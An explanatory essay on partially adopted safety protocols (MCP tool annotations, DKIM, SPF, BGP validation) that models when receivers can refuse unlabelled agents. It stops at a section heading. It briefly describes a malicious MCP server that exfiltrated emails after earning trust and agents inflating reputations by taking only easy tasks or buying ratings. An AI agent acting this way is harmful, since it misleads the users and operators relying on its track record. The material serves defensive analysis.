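# Safety Protocols That Most Agents Do Not Adopt

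## Optional safety protocols and the agents that stay outside them

An optional safety protocol is a technical standard that lets parties on a network show who they are, or how safely they behave, but does not require them to. Email and the web have had such protocols for decades, and AI agents (AI systems that plan and carry out tasks using outside software) have had them for about two years. Adoption tends to stay partial for a long time, so anyone who deals with these parties will meet many that have not adopted the protocol.

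Suppose a user asks an AI agent to clear the old files out of a shared folder. The agent searches the official registry of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely used standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools, and finds a server, a program that offers tools the agent can call. One of these tools deletes files. MCP lets server developers describe a tool's risks in four optional yes-or-no fields, called annotations, including whether the tool only reads data and whether its changes are destructive. This server's developer has filled in none of them, so the agent has only the tool's name, description and list of inputs to judge by. What should it conclude about the server?

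Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from those that users install on their own machines through npm, a large software library, and tried to start each one once. Of the 194 that ran and offered at least one tool, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. Annotation seems somewhat more common on servers that run remotely. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, found no annotation on 26% of the 98,291 tools they counted on such servers. A single publisher that had filled in every field accounted for 45% of all the tools, and without it the share with no annotation rises to 47%.

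Here, an agent is any party in such an ecosystem that may adopt the protocol: a mail sender, a website, a crawler (a program that collects web pages) or an AI agent. A receiver is a party that must decide whether to deal with an agent. An AI agent can fill either role. In the scene above, the tool server is the agent, and the AI agent that wants to call it is the receiver. A label is the record, signature, seal or statement an agent uses to show that it has adopted the protocol. Safety metadata is a label that describes an AI agent or a tool, for example by giving its operator, permissions, test results or safety policy. A population is mixed when some agents carry the label and others, honest or not, do not.

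### The groups in a mixed population

A receiver can sort agents only by whether they have the label, but each group contains very different agents.

Agents without a label include honest agents whose operators may not know of the protocol or may see no benefit in it. They also include bad agents that can succeed without a label. Others are impostors that pose as someone else, such as a bank or a well-known software company, and lack the label because only the real organization can produce it.

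Agents with a label are either honest adopters or imitators, which meet a standard's visible requirements without the behaviour it is meant to certify. Imitators are a significant problem from the start. In a 2021 exchange on a standards mailing list, the email engineer Dave Crocker even wrote that bad actors are always the first to adopt new anti-spam technology (*DKIM and DMARC, Email explained from first principles*, 2021).

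A protocol affects these groups differently. If only the owner of a name can produce the label for it, impostors can no longer pass as the owner, at least with receivers who know that the real owner uses the label. A bad agent that acts under its own name loses nothing by adopting the protocol, and may even seem more respectable.

The receiver needs a rule for agents whose label is missing or cannot be checked. A fail-open default lets the interaction go ahead, as when a bartender serves a customer who has no identity card. This admits bad agents and impostors along with the honest ones. A fail-closed default refuses the interaction, as when a pharmacist will not hand over a prescription drug without the prescription. This shuts out honest agents that have not adopted the protocol, so it is practical only once enough of them have. The share required is called the adoption threshold.

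In practice, most software for AI agents goes ahead without asking for approval by default. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 open-source applications and developer kits that connect AI models to MCP tools, and 32 had no approval step in their default setup.

There are also options between admitting and refusing. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) proposes a low default level of trust for tools whose vendors have not joined its scheme, so that other agents can still use them conservatively. MCP also has a cautious default, which its maintainers explained on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol (2026)). A client should assume that a tool without annotations may change data, possibly destructively, have further effects if called twice, and reach outside systems. For the file-deleting tool,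 this means asking the user first. The default governs how carefully the client acts and implies no judgement of the server's author, since an honest author can offer a destructive tool.

### What an agent can claim with a label

Agents use labels to make three kinds of claim: about identity, about a policy that others should enforce, and about good behaviour. Much confusion comes from mistaking one kind for another.

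Authentication proves who an agent is but not whether it behaves well. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), a standard for signing email, is an example. The owner of a domain, such as a company's web address, publishes a cryptographic key in the internet's directory of names, and the owner's mail system signs each outgoing message with a matching secret key. The receiving mail server checks the signature against the published key. If the check succeeds, as John Levine explains on his blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, the receiver knows only that the message is the one the signer signed and that the domain's management authorised the signature. Spammers can sign their mail too. In *DomainKeys Identified Mail*, Hansen calls it surprising that the signature does not vouch for the truth of anything in the message, even if the signing domain matches the one in the sender's address.

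Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that the web's certificate system "authenticates domains, not conduct". In Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol through which AI agents find and talk to one another, an agent's operator can sign the description that the agent publishes. According to *We Have All the Cards* (2026), these signatures authenticate the publisher and protect the text from tampering, but the reader still has to examine the text because an attacker may have written it.

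With a policy label, the agent publishes a rule and leaves receivers to apply it. A bank might publish a record to ask mail servers to refuse any message in its name that fails authentication, and a website might list the pages that crawlers should leave alone. Anyone can confirm that the rule exists by reading it, but its effect depends on how strict it is and whether receivers follow it.

Receivers would most like to rely on claims about good behaviour, such as "this tool only reads data" or "this agent deletes sensitive information after use". *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company, from certification, which provides assurance about the agent's behaviour or properties.

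An agent's identity is far easier to prove than a claim about its behaviour. A short test shows whether the agent currently controls the secret key, and every receiver that runs it gets the same answer. A claim about behaviour covers future actions, many of them in circumstances that nobody has tried. Chan and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet give useful bounds on whether an AI agent will ever violate a safety constraint, and they warn that certificates may create a false sense of security if meaningful guarantees are not technically possible. Single results can be easier to judge. For example, a receiver that cannot tell how reliable a programming agent is in general can still test the code it delivers.

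A track record is the natural substitute for proof, but agents and the people behind them can manipulate it. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, describe an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark. Its developer released 15 versions that won users' trust, then secretly added code that copied their emails to an outside server. Nothing in the record of the earlier versions could have revealed this. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that inflates its reputation by taking only simple, low-risk tasks. An operator can also buy praise for its agent. Xiong and colleagues studied a public registry in which clients rate AI agents, and estimated that the median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation there was between about a quarter of a cent and six cents, depending on the blockchain.

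Authentication can still be useful. Levine argues that a signature becomes valuable once a receiver has seen a stream of mail from the same domain, because the domain can then earn a good or bad reputation that nobody else can use. But the receiver has to judge the domain's behaviour for itself.

### When a label is informative

While the MCP community was still discussing annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it cannot trust. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), does not solve this problem. It requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The objection is serious because any author can mark a file-deleting tool as read-only. But a label that some bad agents carry can still be useful, depending on how often they carry it compared with trustworthy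 agents.

Write T for a trustworthy agent, U for an untrustworthy one and L for carrying the label. P(T) is then the share of trustworthy agents in the population, and P(L | T) is the share of trustworthy agents that carry the label. A label is good news about an agent if P(T | L), the probability that a labelled agent is trustworthy, is higher than P(T). The condition for this follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

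1. By Bayes' rule, P(T | L) = P(L | T) P(T) / (P(L | T) P(T) + P(L | U) P(U)).
2. This is greater than P(T) exactly when P(L | T) > P(L | T) P(T) + P(L | U) P(U).
3. Since 1 − P(T) = P(U), subtracting P(L | T) P(T) from both sides and dividing by P(U) leaves P(L | T) > P(L | U).

A label is informative if trustworthy agents carry it more often than untrustworthy ones. The derivation follows *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009), which used this condition to test privacy seals on websites. If both groups carry the label at the same rate, it gives no information about trustworthiness. If untrustworthy agents are more likely to obtain it, there is adverse selection, and a receiver should trust a labelled agent less than an unlabelled one.

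Suppose 25 of 100 agents carry a label, and an investigation finds that 5 of those 25 are bad. That 20% rate isn't enough to tell whether the labeling scheme has failed, because the answer also depends on how many of the other 75 agents are bad, as two possible populations show.

| | 40 of the 100 agents are bad | 10 of the 100 agents are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy agents with the label | 20 of 60 (33%) | 20 of 90 (22%) |
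| Bad agents with the label | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Bad share among label holders | 5 of 25 (20%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| Bad share among agents without the label | 35 of 75 (47%) | 5 of 75 (7%) |

If 40 agents in the population are bad, knowing that an agent has the label halves the probability that it is bad, from 40% to 20%. If only 10 are bad, the label is a warning, because the same 25 label holders are twice as likely to be bad as the population as a whole, at 20% rather than 10%. The share of bad agents among label holders is therefore informative only when compared with their share in the whole population or, equivalently, among agents without the label. The groups compared must also be similar. For example, if only commercial websites ever apply for a seal, hobby sites are a poor comparison for the sites that hold it.

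The table also applies to the AI agent and its silent tool server. In the population with 40 bad agents, having the label moves the estimate by 20 percentage points, but lacking it moves the estimate by only 7. The overall share of bad agents is the average of the shares in the two groups, weighted by their size, so the share in a large unlabelled group is always close to the overall share. Even a label that no bad agent could obtain would barely change the estimate for unlabelled agents while few agents carried it. If 40 of 100 agents were bad and 5 honest ones carried the label, 40 of the remaining 95, or 42%, would be bad.

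In Afsar's sample of 194 MCP servers, 122 (about 63%) had no annotations. A missing annotation can therefore multiply the probability that a server is bad by at most 1.6 (1/0.63), and by that much only if no bad server ever annotates its tools. If 5% of the servers were bad, at most 8% of those without annotations would be. An AI agent therefore has good reason to ask its user before it deletes anything, but hardly any reason to infer from missing annotations that the server is malicious. It would have more reason if the server claimed to come from a company that labels everything it publishes, since a missing label would then point to an impostor.

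Testing a real label this way requires counts of good and bad agents with and without it, preferably over many years. MCP has existed only since November 2024. Email and the web are worth studying here because both have decades of measured partial adoption. Adoption of internet protocols can be very low. Bucknall and colleagues note that DNSSEC, a set of protocols from 2005 that adds signatures to the directory of internet names, still has adoption rates in the single digits.

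## When a receiver can afford to refuse agents that have not adopted

Ozment and Schechter (2006) wrote *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* when DNSSEC was a year old, to work out what would lead people to use it. In their model, each user of an existing network decides whether to add a security protocol. Adopting costs a user c. The benefit, B(x), grows with the share x of users who have adopted, because a protected connection needs protection at both ends. Users can adopt at any time and lose nothing by waiting, so each adopts once B(x) exceeds c. The bootstrapping problem occurs when B(x) is below c while x is small, so nobody adopts first, even if everyone would gain from adopting together.

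For the shape of B(x) they use a formula based on Odlyzko and Tilly's work on the value of networks: B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = e^M − 1 and M is the benefit to each user once everyone has adopted. The curve rises quickly at first and then flattens. Setting B(x) equal to c gives the tipping point:

x = (e^c − 1) / (e^M − 1)

If full adoption is worth 3 to each user and adopting costs 2, adoption continues by itself only once it passes a tipping point of 33%. These numbers are illustrative, since Ozment and Schechter did not fit the curve to data.

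### A message without proof

Protocols that prove who sent a message are even harder to get started. Suppose Bob receives an unsigned email that claims to come from Alice. If Alice signs all her mail, the message is a forgery and Bob should refuse it, but if she has never adopted signing, it may well be genuine. If Bob accepts unsigned mail, a forger only has to leave out the signature, so Alice gains almost nothing by signing. If he refuses it, he loses mail from every honest sender who has not adopted signing. That loss is largest when few people have adopted, which is also when B(x) is smallest.

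Bob's problem disappears if he can reliably find out whether Alice signs her mail. SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, solves the same problem by keeping a record. Once a server has proved its identity, the user's program requires proof on every later visit. This works because people mostly log in to the same few servers. It helps little on the web, where people constantly visit sites for the first time. Ozment and Schechter hoped that DNSSEC would let any domain's owner declare in an unforgeable record that the domain always authenticates itself. DMARC later let domain owners make this kind of declaration for email.

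### The adoption threshold

Without such a declaration, the receiver has to weigh the honest agents it would turn away against the bad ones it would keep out. Suppose that 90 of 100 agents are honest and 10 are bad. The receiver loses v for each honest agent it refuses and 3v for each bad agent it admits. A share x of the honest agents carry the label, and for now no bad agent does. Refusing everyone without the label avoids a loss of 30v from bad agents but causes a loss of 90(1 − x)v from honest ones. The receiver is better off refusing them when 30 > 90(1 − x), that is, when x is above 2/3.

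Now suppose half of the bad agents obtain the label. Refusal keeps out only the other 5 and prevents losses of 15v, so the threshold rises to 5/6. If every bad agent obtains the label, refusal prevents no losses, so it is never worthwhile, however many honest agents adopt.

More generally, let there be H honest agents and N bad ones, let a share q of the bad ones carry the label, and let a bad agent do k times as much harm as the loss of an honest one. The threshold is then 1 − kN(1 − q)/H. With 90 honest and 10 bad agents, it moves a great deal with the harm:

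| Harm from admitting a bad agent | Threshold if no bad agent has the label | Threshold if half of them have it |
|---|---|---|
| v | 89% | 94% |
| 3v | 67% | 83% |
| 6v | 33% | 67% |
| 9v | 0% | 50% |

A fail-closed default can make sense even when few agents have adopted the protocol, if the harm is great enough. When each dishonest agent does more than 9v of harm, admitting all 100 agents does the receiver more harm than the 90 honest ones are worth to it, so without a label it would do best to refuse everyone. Requiring the label then excludes no one who would otherwise have been admitted, and it lets the receiver deal with the agents that carry it.

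The harm depends on the task as well as on the receiver. An AI agent could reasonably use an unlabelled tool to look up the weather but refuse an unlabelled tool that deletes files, even though the share of labelled tools is the same in both cases.

A receiver can also apply the rule to a single agent, refusing it if the chance that it is bad is above 1/(1 + k), which is 25% when the harm is 3v. Suppose 10 of 100 agents are bad. If nobody has adopted, the chance that an unlabelled agent is bad is 10%. Once two thirds of the 90 honest agents have the label, 30 honest and 10 bad agents remain without it, so the chance reaches 25% even though the bad agents are no worse than before.

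A cheap check can make refusal unnecessary. Suppose that asking the user, or testing the agent in a closed environment, exposes every bad agent and costs 0.2v per agent. If no agents have adopted, checking 100 of them costs 20v, less than the 30v of harm from admitting them unchecked. Checking also remains cheaper than refusing until about 97% of the honest agents have adopted. Real checks miss some bad agents, so the advantage is smaller in practice. But where a fairly good check exists, the label benefits an honest agent mainly by letting it skip the check.

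### How refusal and adoption depend on each other

Honest agents have good reason to adopt once receivers refuse agents that have not adopted, and receivers can do this once enough honest agents have adopted. Ozment and Schechter compare the two sides of DNSSEC to owners of video recorders and shops that rent out films, where neither side gains much until the other has grown. A population can therefore stay for a long time in a state where few agents adopt and no receiver refuses, even though near-universal adoption would also be stable and would leave most of the population better off.

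Differences in how much harm a bad agent does to each receiver can break the circle. Suppose that a fifth of receivers face a harm of 10v, two fifths a harm of 6v and the remaining two fifths a harm of 3v, and that no bad agent can obtain the label. The first fifth refuse unlabelled agents from the start. An honest agent without the label then loses a fifth of its business, so it adopts if adopting costs less than that. If 40% of honest agents adopt for this reason, adoption passes the 33% at which receivers with a harm of 6v start refusing too. Unlabelled agents have then lost three fifths of their business. If another 30% of honest agents adopt in response, adoption reaches 70%, which is enough for the last group of receivers to refuse unlabelled agents as well.

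The outcome is fragile. Adoption would have stopped after the first round if only 30% of honest agents had found the label worth getting. It would also have stalled if the refusals had led half of the bad agents to get the label, because receivers with a harm of 6v would then have waited until 67% of honest agents had it before refusing agents without it.

Chan, Dash and colleagues (2006), in *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols*, found an equally sharp divide when they simulated the spread of secure internet routing. In their simulation, a network adopted a protocol if doing so raised the probability that its traffic was safe from diversion by more than a set threshold, which represented the cost of adoption. In one run, with the 25 best-connected networks as the first adopters, every network adopted when the threshold was below 2.3 percentage points, and almost none did when it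 was higher. The same pattern appeared in every version of the simulation they tried. A small increase in a protocol's cost may therefore leave it with almost no users.

### Six ways to start adoption

Ozment and Schechter list six ways to get a protocol past its tipping point. The most forceful is a global mandate, which penalises everyone who does not adopt, so that even the first adopter gains by avoiding the penalty. No government can impose one on the whole internet. A partial mandate covers only some users, in the hope that the rest will follow once enough have adopted. For example, Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol. The merchants complied, but most other sites did not follow. In 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 certificates for HTTPS servers, while .com alone had 40 million registered names. HTTPS became the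 default only years later, after free certificates became available and browsers began warning users about sites without it.

A protocol's designers can also bundle it with something that people want for other reasons. IPsec, which encrypts internet traffic, came with the new version of the Internet Protocol, but that alone did not make people use IPsec.

Adoption within a subnetwork works when a single organisation gets most of the benefit internally. Companies bought their first fax machines to connect their own offices. SSH spread in a similar way, because an administrator could order the switch for a whole organisation, which then got nearly the full benefit at once. A company that runs both its AI agents and the tools they call can likewise require safety metadata on every internal tool without waiting for anyone else.

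Where no single organisation is large enough, several can agree to adopt together, but someone has to recruit the partners and make sure they keep their word. Finally, a subsidy lowers the cost of adopting, as when the US Department of Homeland Security paid for free DNSSEC software. In the example with a full benefit of 3, cutting the cost from 2 to 1 lowers the tipping point from 33% to 9%.

Ozment and Schechter expected bundled standards, subsidised software and a mandate for US government agencies to be enough, together, for widespread adoption of DNSSEC among those who stood to benefit. Its low adoption today shows that they were too optimistic. The model explains why a push is necessary, but a planner cannot use it to work out how large the push must be, because nobody knows the shape of B(x) in advance.

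### Routers that prefer the label but do not insist on it

The simple form of the model also assumes that all agents count equally, that the cost of adopting is fixed, and that no agent's benefit falls when others adopt. Internet routing is a good place to test these assumptions because researchers have a fairly detailed map of which networks connect to each other.

The internet consists of about 78,000 separately run networks belonging to internet providers, companies, universities and others. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach and by what route. BGP does not check these announcements, so an attacker can claim someone else's addresses and divert their traffic. One protection is origin validation, in which the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce it, and other networks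 compare announcements with the record. A second, path validation, uses signatures to check the whole route, but a route counts as secure only if every network along it has adopted path validation.

Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013), in *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, asked how much path validation would add if origin validation were already in place everywhere. An adopter that refused unsigned routes would lose contact with every part of the internet that has not adopted, so it can only prefer signed ones. In a survey of 100 network operators on how strong that preference would be, 10% said they would rank security first. Another 20% would rank it second, after business considerations (a route through a customer earns money, one through a provider costs money, and one through a "peer" is free). The largest group, 41%, would rank it third, after business considerations and route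 length. The rest did not answer.

They then simulated attacks on a map of 39,056 networks from September 2012. In each attack, one network falsely claimed a direct link to its victim, which origin validation does not detect. They measured security as the average share of networks that still chose a genuine route to the victim, which was at least 60% with origin validation alone.

Next they calculated the best result that path validation could achieve, whichever networks adopted it. If operators ranked security third, the share could not exceed 75%, a gain of at most 15 points. The ceiling was 89% if they ranked it second and nearly 100% if they ranked it first. Gains were smaller in more realistic scenarios. When half of all networks adopted, including the largest providers, security improved by about 24 points if operators ranked it first and by much less otherwise. In another scenario,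 the adopters were the 13 Tier 1 networks, which sit at the top of the hierarchy, and those of their customers that have no customers of their own. Together they made up a fifth of the internet, yet their own security improved by less than 0.2% when operators ranked security second or third.

The main reason is the downgrade, in which a network drops a signed route for an unsigned one. One web-hosting company on the map normally reaches Level 3, a Tier 1, over a signed route that it pays for. When an attacker falsely announces a direct link to Level 3, the company receives a free, unsigned route through a peer. The company ranks cost above security when choosing routes, so its routers drop the signed route and send the traffic to the attacker. The protocol fails to protect the company and Level 3 even though both have adopted it. Most of the signed routes that survived an attack belonged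 to networks that would have avoided the attacker anyway. Lychev and colleagues therefore warn against measuring security by the number of signed routes in normal conditions.

The best choice of first adopters also depends on whether adopters refuse insecure routes. In the simulation by Chan, Dash and colleagues, Tier 1s were much better first adopters than government or university networks, even when there were a tenth as many of them. Lychev and colleagues point out that this simulation belongs to a line of work that assumes adopters never accept insecure routes. Without that assumption, Tier 1s are a poor choice, because most networks pay to reach them and a false route to a Tier 1 is often cheaper than the real one. Lychev and colleagues recommend starting with the next tier of providers, although the early gains there were also small, at about 1%.

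Routing is an especially hard case because every network on the route has to adopt. If half of all networks adopted at random, only about 6% of routes through four networks (0.5 to the fourth power) would be signed from end to end. An AI agent that calls a tool directly has only one other party to check, but the problem of ranking also applies to agents. If the agent chose tools by price and fit and used safety metadata only to break ties, a malicious tool would only have to be cheaper or look more suitable to be chosen.

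Ranking security first prevents nearly all downgrades, but one network's adoption can then lead another that has not adopted to take a false route. This can also happen when security ranks second. Lychev and colleagues give the example of a Polish internet provider that had not adopted. It had a genuine route of 3 steps to an online music service, so it ignored an attacker's false route, which appeared to have 5. Then the company that supplied its connection adopted the protocol and switched to a signed but longer route. This lengthened the Polish provider's genuine route to 6 steps, so it took the false one. Such cases were rare, and more networks gained from their neighbours' adoption than lost, but these cases contradict the assumption that benefits never fall as adoption spreads. Lychev and colleagues proved that this harm cannot occur when operators rank security third, the ranking under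 which the protocol achieves least.

### Refusing only what contradicts a record

Origin validation has spread much further, partly because of its design. A validating network classifies each announcement as valid if it matches a published record, invalid if it contradicts one, and unknown if no record exists. It usually refuses only invalid announcements, so networks that have published nothing stay reachable, and a receiver can start refusing long before most others have adopted. Each record serves as the declaration that Bob needed from Alice. However, addresses without a record get no protection.

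*Routing security in APAC* (2026), a review by APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, found that 60.3% of routes worldwide were valid in early 2026, 37.7% had no record and 2.0% were invalid. By late July, records covered 67% of address blocks, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026). Only 2.5% of networks had records for a newer form of path security.

Coordination can greatly speed up adoption. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that China had records for 4% of its routes in April 2026 and 81% by July. The national registry published the records for the country's large internet providers, and most of the growth came from a few very large records.

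Far fewer networks refuse invalid routes than publish records. In *RoVista+*, Chung (2026) tested 21,827 networks by publishing a false record for his team's own addresses, showing it to selected validators and watching which networks lost contact. He found that 2,942 networks (13%) were fully protected, and only 1,127 (5%) did the validation themselves. Publishing a record protects a network's own addresses, while refusing invalid routes largely protects other people's. Slides presented at the IETF, which sets internet standards, describe networks that publish records but have less reason to refuse invalid routes.

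Some agents' refusals have more effect than others'. When Comcast began refusing a test route, 94 other networks lost it at the same moment, which Chung takes as a sign that Comcast was filtering routes for them. Kentik finds that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet because so many major networks reject them. The largest networks are therefore very useful in origin validation, where they refuse bad routes, but would add little as early adopters of path validation, because most would only prefer good routes.

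The harm from an error also grows as more receivers refuse, because a network that makes a mistake in its own record becomes unreachable from every network that validates. North Korea once cut off its whole internet this way, with a faulty record for its four routes. Refusal also harms receivers when it blocks their routes to networks that have only made a mistake. *Beyond the Next Hop* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,838 address blocks with invalid announcements under IPv6, the newer addressing system. For two thirds of them, the network behind the invalid announcement also had an acceptable route to a larger block containing the same addresses, which looks more like a configuration problem than a theft.

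*Right the Ship* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) names the fear of blocking legitimate routes as a critical reason why some networks hold back. *RPKI-ROV Gap Analysis* (Cheng, 2026) likewise links smaller networks' reluctance to lost connectivity. Measurements by Tian and colleagues are consistent with this. About a quarter of their test paths led exclusively to the invalid origin when the invalid route was the only one, compared with fewer than 10% when there was an acceptable alternative. Networks seem more willing to refuse a route when they have an alternative, though some of the difference arises because a single network along the way can redirect the traffic.

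Even a network that refuses every invalid route depends on the networks that carry its traffic onward. In early 2025 the operator SEACOM correctly discarded another company's announcement claiming 256 addresses that belonged to SingNet, a provider in Singapore. But SEACOM's traffic to SingNet passed through TI Sparkle, which had accepted the false announcement, so traffic for those addresses still went to the wrong place. Nothing in SEACOM's own routing table showed this. *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) documents the case and calls it stealthy hijacking.

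They also estimated how common the risk is, using a map of 77,600 networks, of which 7,275 validated in March 2025. For attacks that claim part of a victim's address block, validation had cut the success rate of visible hijacks from about 99% to 42%, but raised that of hidden hijacks from zero to 14%. Overall, attackers succeeded far less often than before. Every hidden hijack would also have been possible without validation, but the affected network would have had a chance to notice it. An AI agent that vets the agent it hires, but not the agents to which that one passes on the work, could be misled in much the same way.

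The hidden risk first grows with adoption and then shrinks. Counting all types of attack, it was 10.5% in October 2023, when about 1% of networks validated, and 14.5% in March 2025, when about 10% did. In the simulations by Chen and colleagues, it falls back to about 10% if another tenth of networks start validating, and it nearly disappears once more than 40% validate.

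## SPF: spammers among the early adopters of email authentication

Email, like internet routing, began with no checks on what the other side claimed. Mail servers pass messages using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which dates from 1982 and lets the sending server give any address as the sender. Each message has two sender addresses. One is on the "envelope" and is where servers return undeliverable mail, and the other is in the From line that the reader sees. A spammer could put a bank's address in both, or the address of a stranger, who would then receive the complaints and the returned mail.

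The Sender Policy Framework (SPF), which appeared in 2003, protects the envelope address. A domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send mail for it, and receivers check arriving mail against the list.

### How the check works

Suppose a bank sends all its mail from 16 internet addresses. It adds one line of text to its entry in the internet's directory of names:

`v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.0/28 -all`

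The first term gives the version of SPF, the second permits the 16 addresses that start at 192.0.2.0, and the last asks receivers to reject mail from anywhere else. When a message arrives, the receiving server takes three steps:

1. It notes the internet address of the server that is connecting. A sender cannot easily fake this, because the two servers have to exchange data.
2. It takes the domain from the envelope address and looks up that domain's SPF record.
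3. It compares the connecting address with the terms of the record from left to right and stops at the first match.

The result is a pass if the record permits the server and a fail if the record rules it out. An owner who is unsure that the list is complete can end the record with `~all` instead of `-all`. Servers missing from the list then get a softfail, which means they are probably not authorised but the owner does not insist that receivers refuse their mail. A neutral result means the owner takes no position on whether the server is authorised. If the domain has no record, the result is none, and the receiver has no more information than it had before SPF existed.

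Legitimate mail can fail the SPF check. For example, when a university forwards a graduate's mail to a private account, the message arrives from the university's server, which is not on the original sender's list. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich et al., 2026) points out that SPF also ignores the From line. A spammer can put their own domain on the envelope, pass the check, and still show the reader a bank's address in the From line. DMARC, a later standard, closes this gap.

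SPF has spread slowly. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, 2023) cites a 2014 survey that found SPF records for about 37% of the million most popular websites. For 2023, the paper reports records for 60% of the top million and for 56.5% of the more than 12 million domains scanned.

### The early counts

Spammers adopted SPF almost at once. CipherTrust's *Spammers Are Also Adopting SPF Standard* (2004), a press release from an email security company, covers mail that its customers received between May and August 2004. In that mail, 34% more spam than legitimate mail passed SPF, and a spam message was three times as likely to pass as to fail. CipherTrust concluded that SPF was no use for identifying spam but recommended it against forgery.

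That conclusion goes too far because it does not account for how much of all mail was spam. If 134 spam messages pass for every 100 legitimate ones, 57% of the mail that passes is spam. But Pew Research Center (2005) cites MessageLabs, a filtering company, as reporting that spam averaged 73% of all mail in 2004. Out of 1,000 messages, 730 would then be spam and 270 legitimate. If 50 of the legitimate messages passed, 67 of the spam messages did too, which gives pass rates of 19% and 9%. Legitimate mail was therefore about twice as likely to pass. The estimate is rough because the two companies measured different customers' mail, but a pass would have been uninformative only if spam had made up as little as 57% of all mail.

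The next count looked worse for SPF. MX Logic (2005), another security company, examined 17.7 million messages from one week in June 2005. Nine percent came from domains with an SPF record, and 84% of those messages came from what the company called "spam sending domains". The trade press reported that spammers were the most likely users of email authentication.

Again the comparison needs the share of spam in all mail. According to Chief Marketer's *Spam Drops in 2005*, MX Logic's own average for the year was 68%, with a low of 60% in May and a high of 78% in November. ClickZ's *The Deadly Duo* (2006) gives 75 to 80% for the mail handled by Postini, a competitor. Most of the 84% therefore reflects how common spam was everywhere. What remains depends heavily on the base rate, if the 84% is read as a share of messages:

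| Spam as a share of all mail | Share of spam from domains with a record | Share of legitimate mail from domains with a record |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 11.1% | 4.5% |
| 80% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| 84% | 9.0% | 9.0% |

An SPF record looks like a clear warning if we use MX Logic's own average, but it is nearly neutral if we use Postini's upper figure. The count suggests adverse selection because the published rates are all below 84%, but the 84% alone cannot prove it.

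It is also unclear what MX Logic counted. Readers of the Linux news site LWN argued about this in *Spammers Most Likely Users Of E-Mail Authentication* (2005). One suspected that the 84% was a share of domains. Spammers go through many domains, while AOL or Hotmail sends huge amounts of mail from a few, so counting domains would make spam's share look far larger than counting messages would. Another asked how the company knew which domain a message came from. If it read only the From line, a message forged in Yahoo's name would have counted as mail from Yahoo, whatever the SPF result.

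### Four million messages

A much better measurement followed in 2011. For *How is E-mail Sender Authentication Used and Misused?*, Mori, Takahashi and colleagues collected a month of delivery logs from one enterprise network, with 3,974,819 messages from about 142,000 sending addresses. Commercial anti-spam software had already scored each message by its content. The researchers looked up the sending domains' SPF records and worked out what result each message would get. The table leaves out 63,443 messages in neither class, and the percentages are calculated from the counts.

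| SPF result | Spam | Legitimate mail | Spam as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 174,380 (11%) | 1,073,666 (46%) | 14% |
| Neutral | 22,750 (1%) | 24,933 (1%) | 48% |
| Softfail | 108,517 (7%) | 156,097 (7%) | 41% |
| Fail | 85,152 (5%) | 24,574 (1%) | 78% |
| None | 1,175,843 (75%) | 1,065,464 (45%) | 52% |
| All messages | 1,566,642 | 2,344,734 | 40% |

Legitimate mail passed four times as often as spam (46% against 11%), so a pass lowered the chance that a message was spam from 40% to 14%. A fail was a strong sign of spam, but few messages failed, and rejecting them all would have stopped only 5% of the spam. A softfail was useless as evidence, because 41% of the messages that got one were spam, about the same share as in all the mail.

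Messages without a record were the largest group, and the lack of a record raised the chance that a message was spam only from 40% to 52%. A receiver that refused them all would have stopped 75% of the spam and lost 45% of the legitimate mail, or 91 legitimate messages for every 100 spam messages. Few companies would accept that, because losing an order does much more harm than receiving another advertisement. If losing a legitimate message does as much harm as admitting ten spam messages, then by the formula for the adoption threshold, refusal would have been worthwhile only once 95% of legitimate mail came from domains with a record. The actual share was 55%, and the threshold would have been higher if spammers had responded by publishing records of their own.

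Mori and colleagues also counted SPF records by domain, and the result depends on which domains are compared. The fairest comparison is between domains that the same network had seen sending almost nothing but legitimate mail, of which 45% had a record, and domains that had sent it almost nothing but spam, of which 21% did. Another comparison would, taken alone, suggest adverse selection, since 37% of the domains on a blocklist kept by Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation, had a record, compared with 21% of the domains on a list of free email providers. However, Mori and colleagues warn that some providers own many mail domains for which they never published a record.

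The study covers a single network, and another company's mail might look different. The anti-spam software must also have misjudged some messages. Those errors would have made the two columns look more alike than they were, unless the errors were correlated with the SPF results.

The logs also omit mail stopped by greylisting, in which a server rejects the first message from an unknown sender with a temporary error. A proper mail server tries again later, but most spamming programs do not. The omission probably made SPF look less informative than it was, because much of the missing mail came from hijacked computers, which rarely passed SPF. Of about 115,000 addresses in the logs that were on a blocklist for such machines, only 94 ever passed.

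### Why spammers publish records

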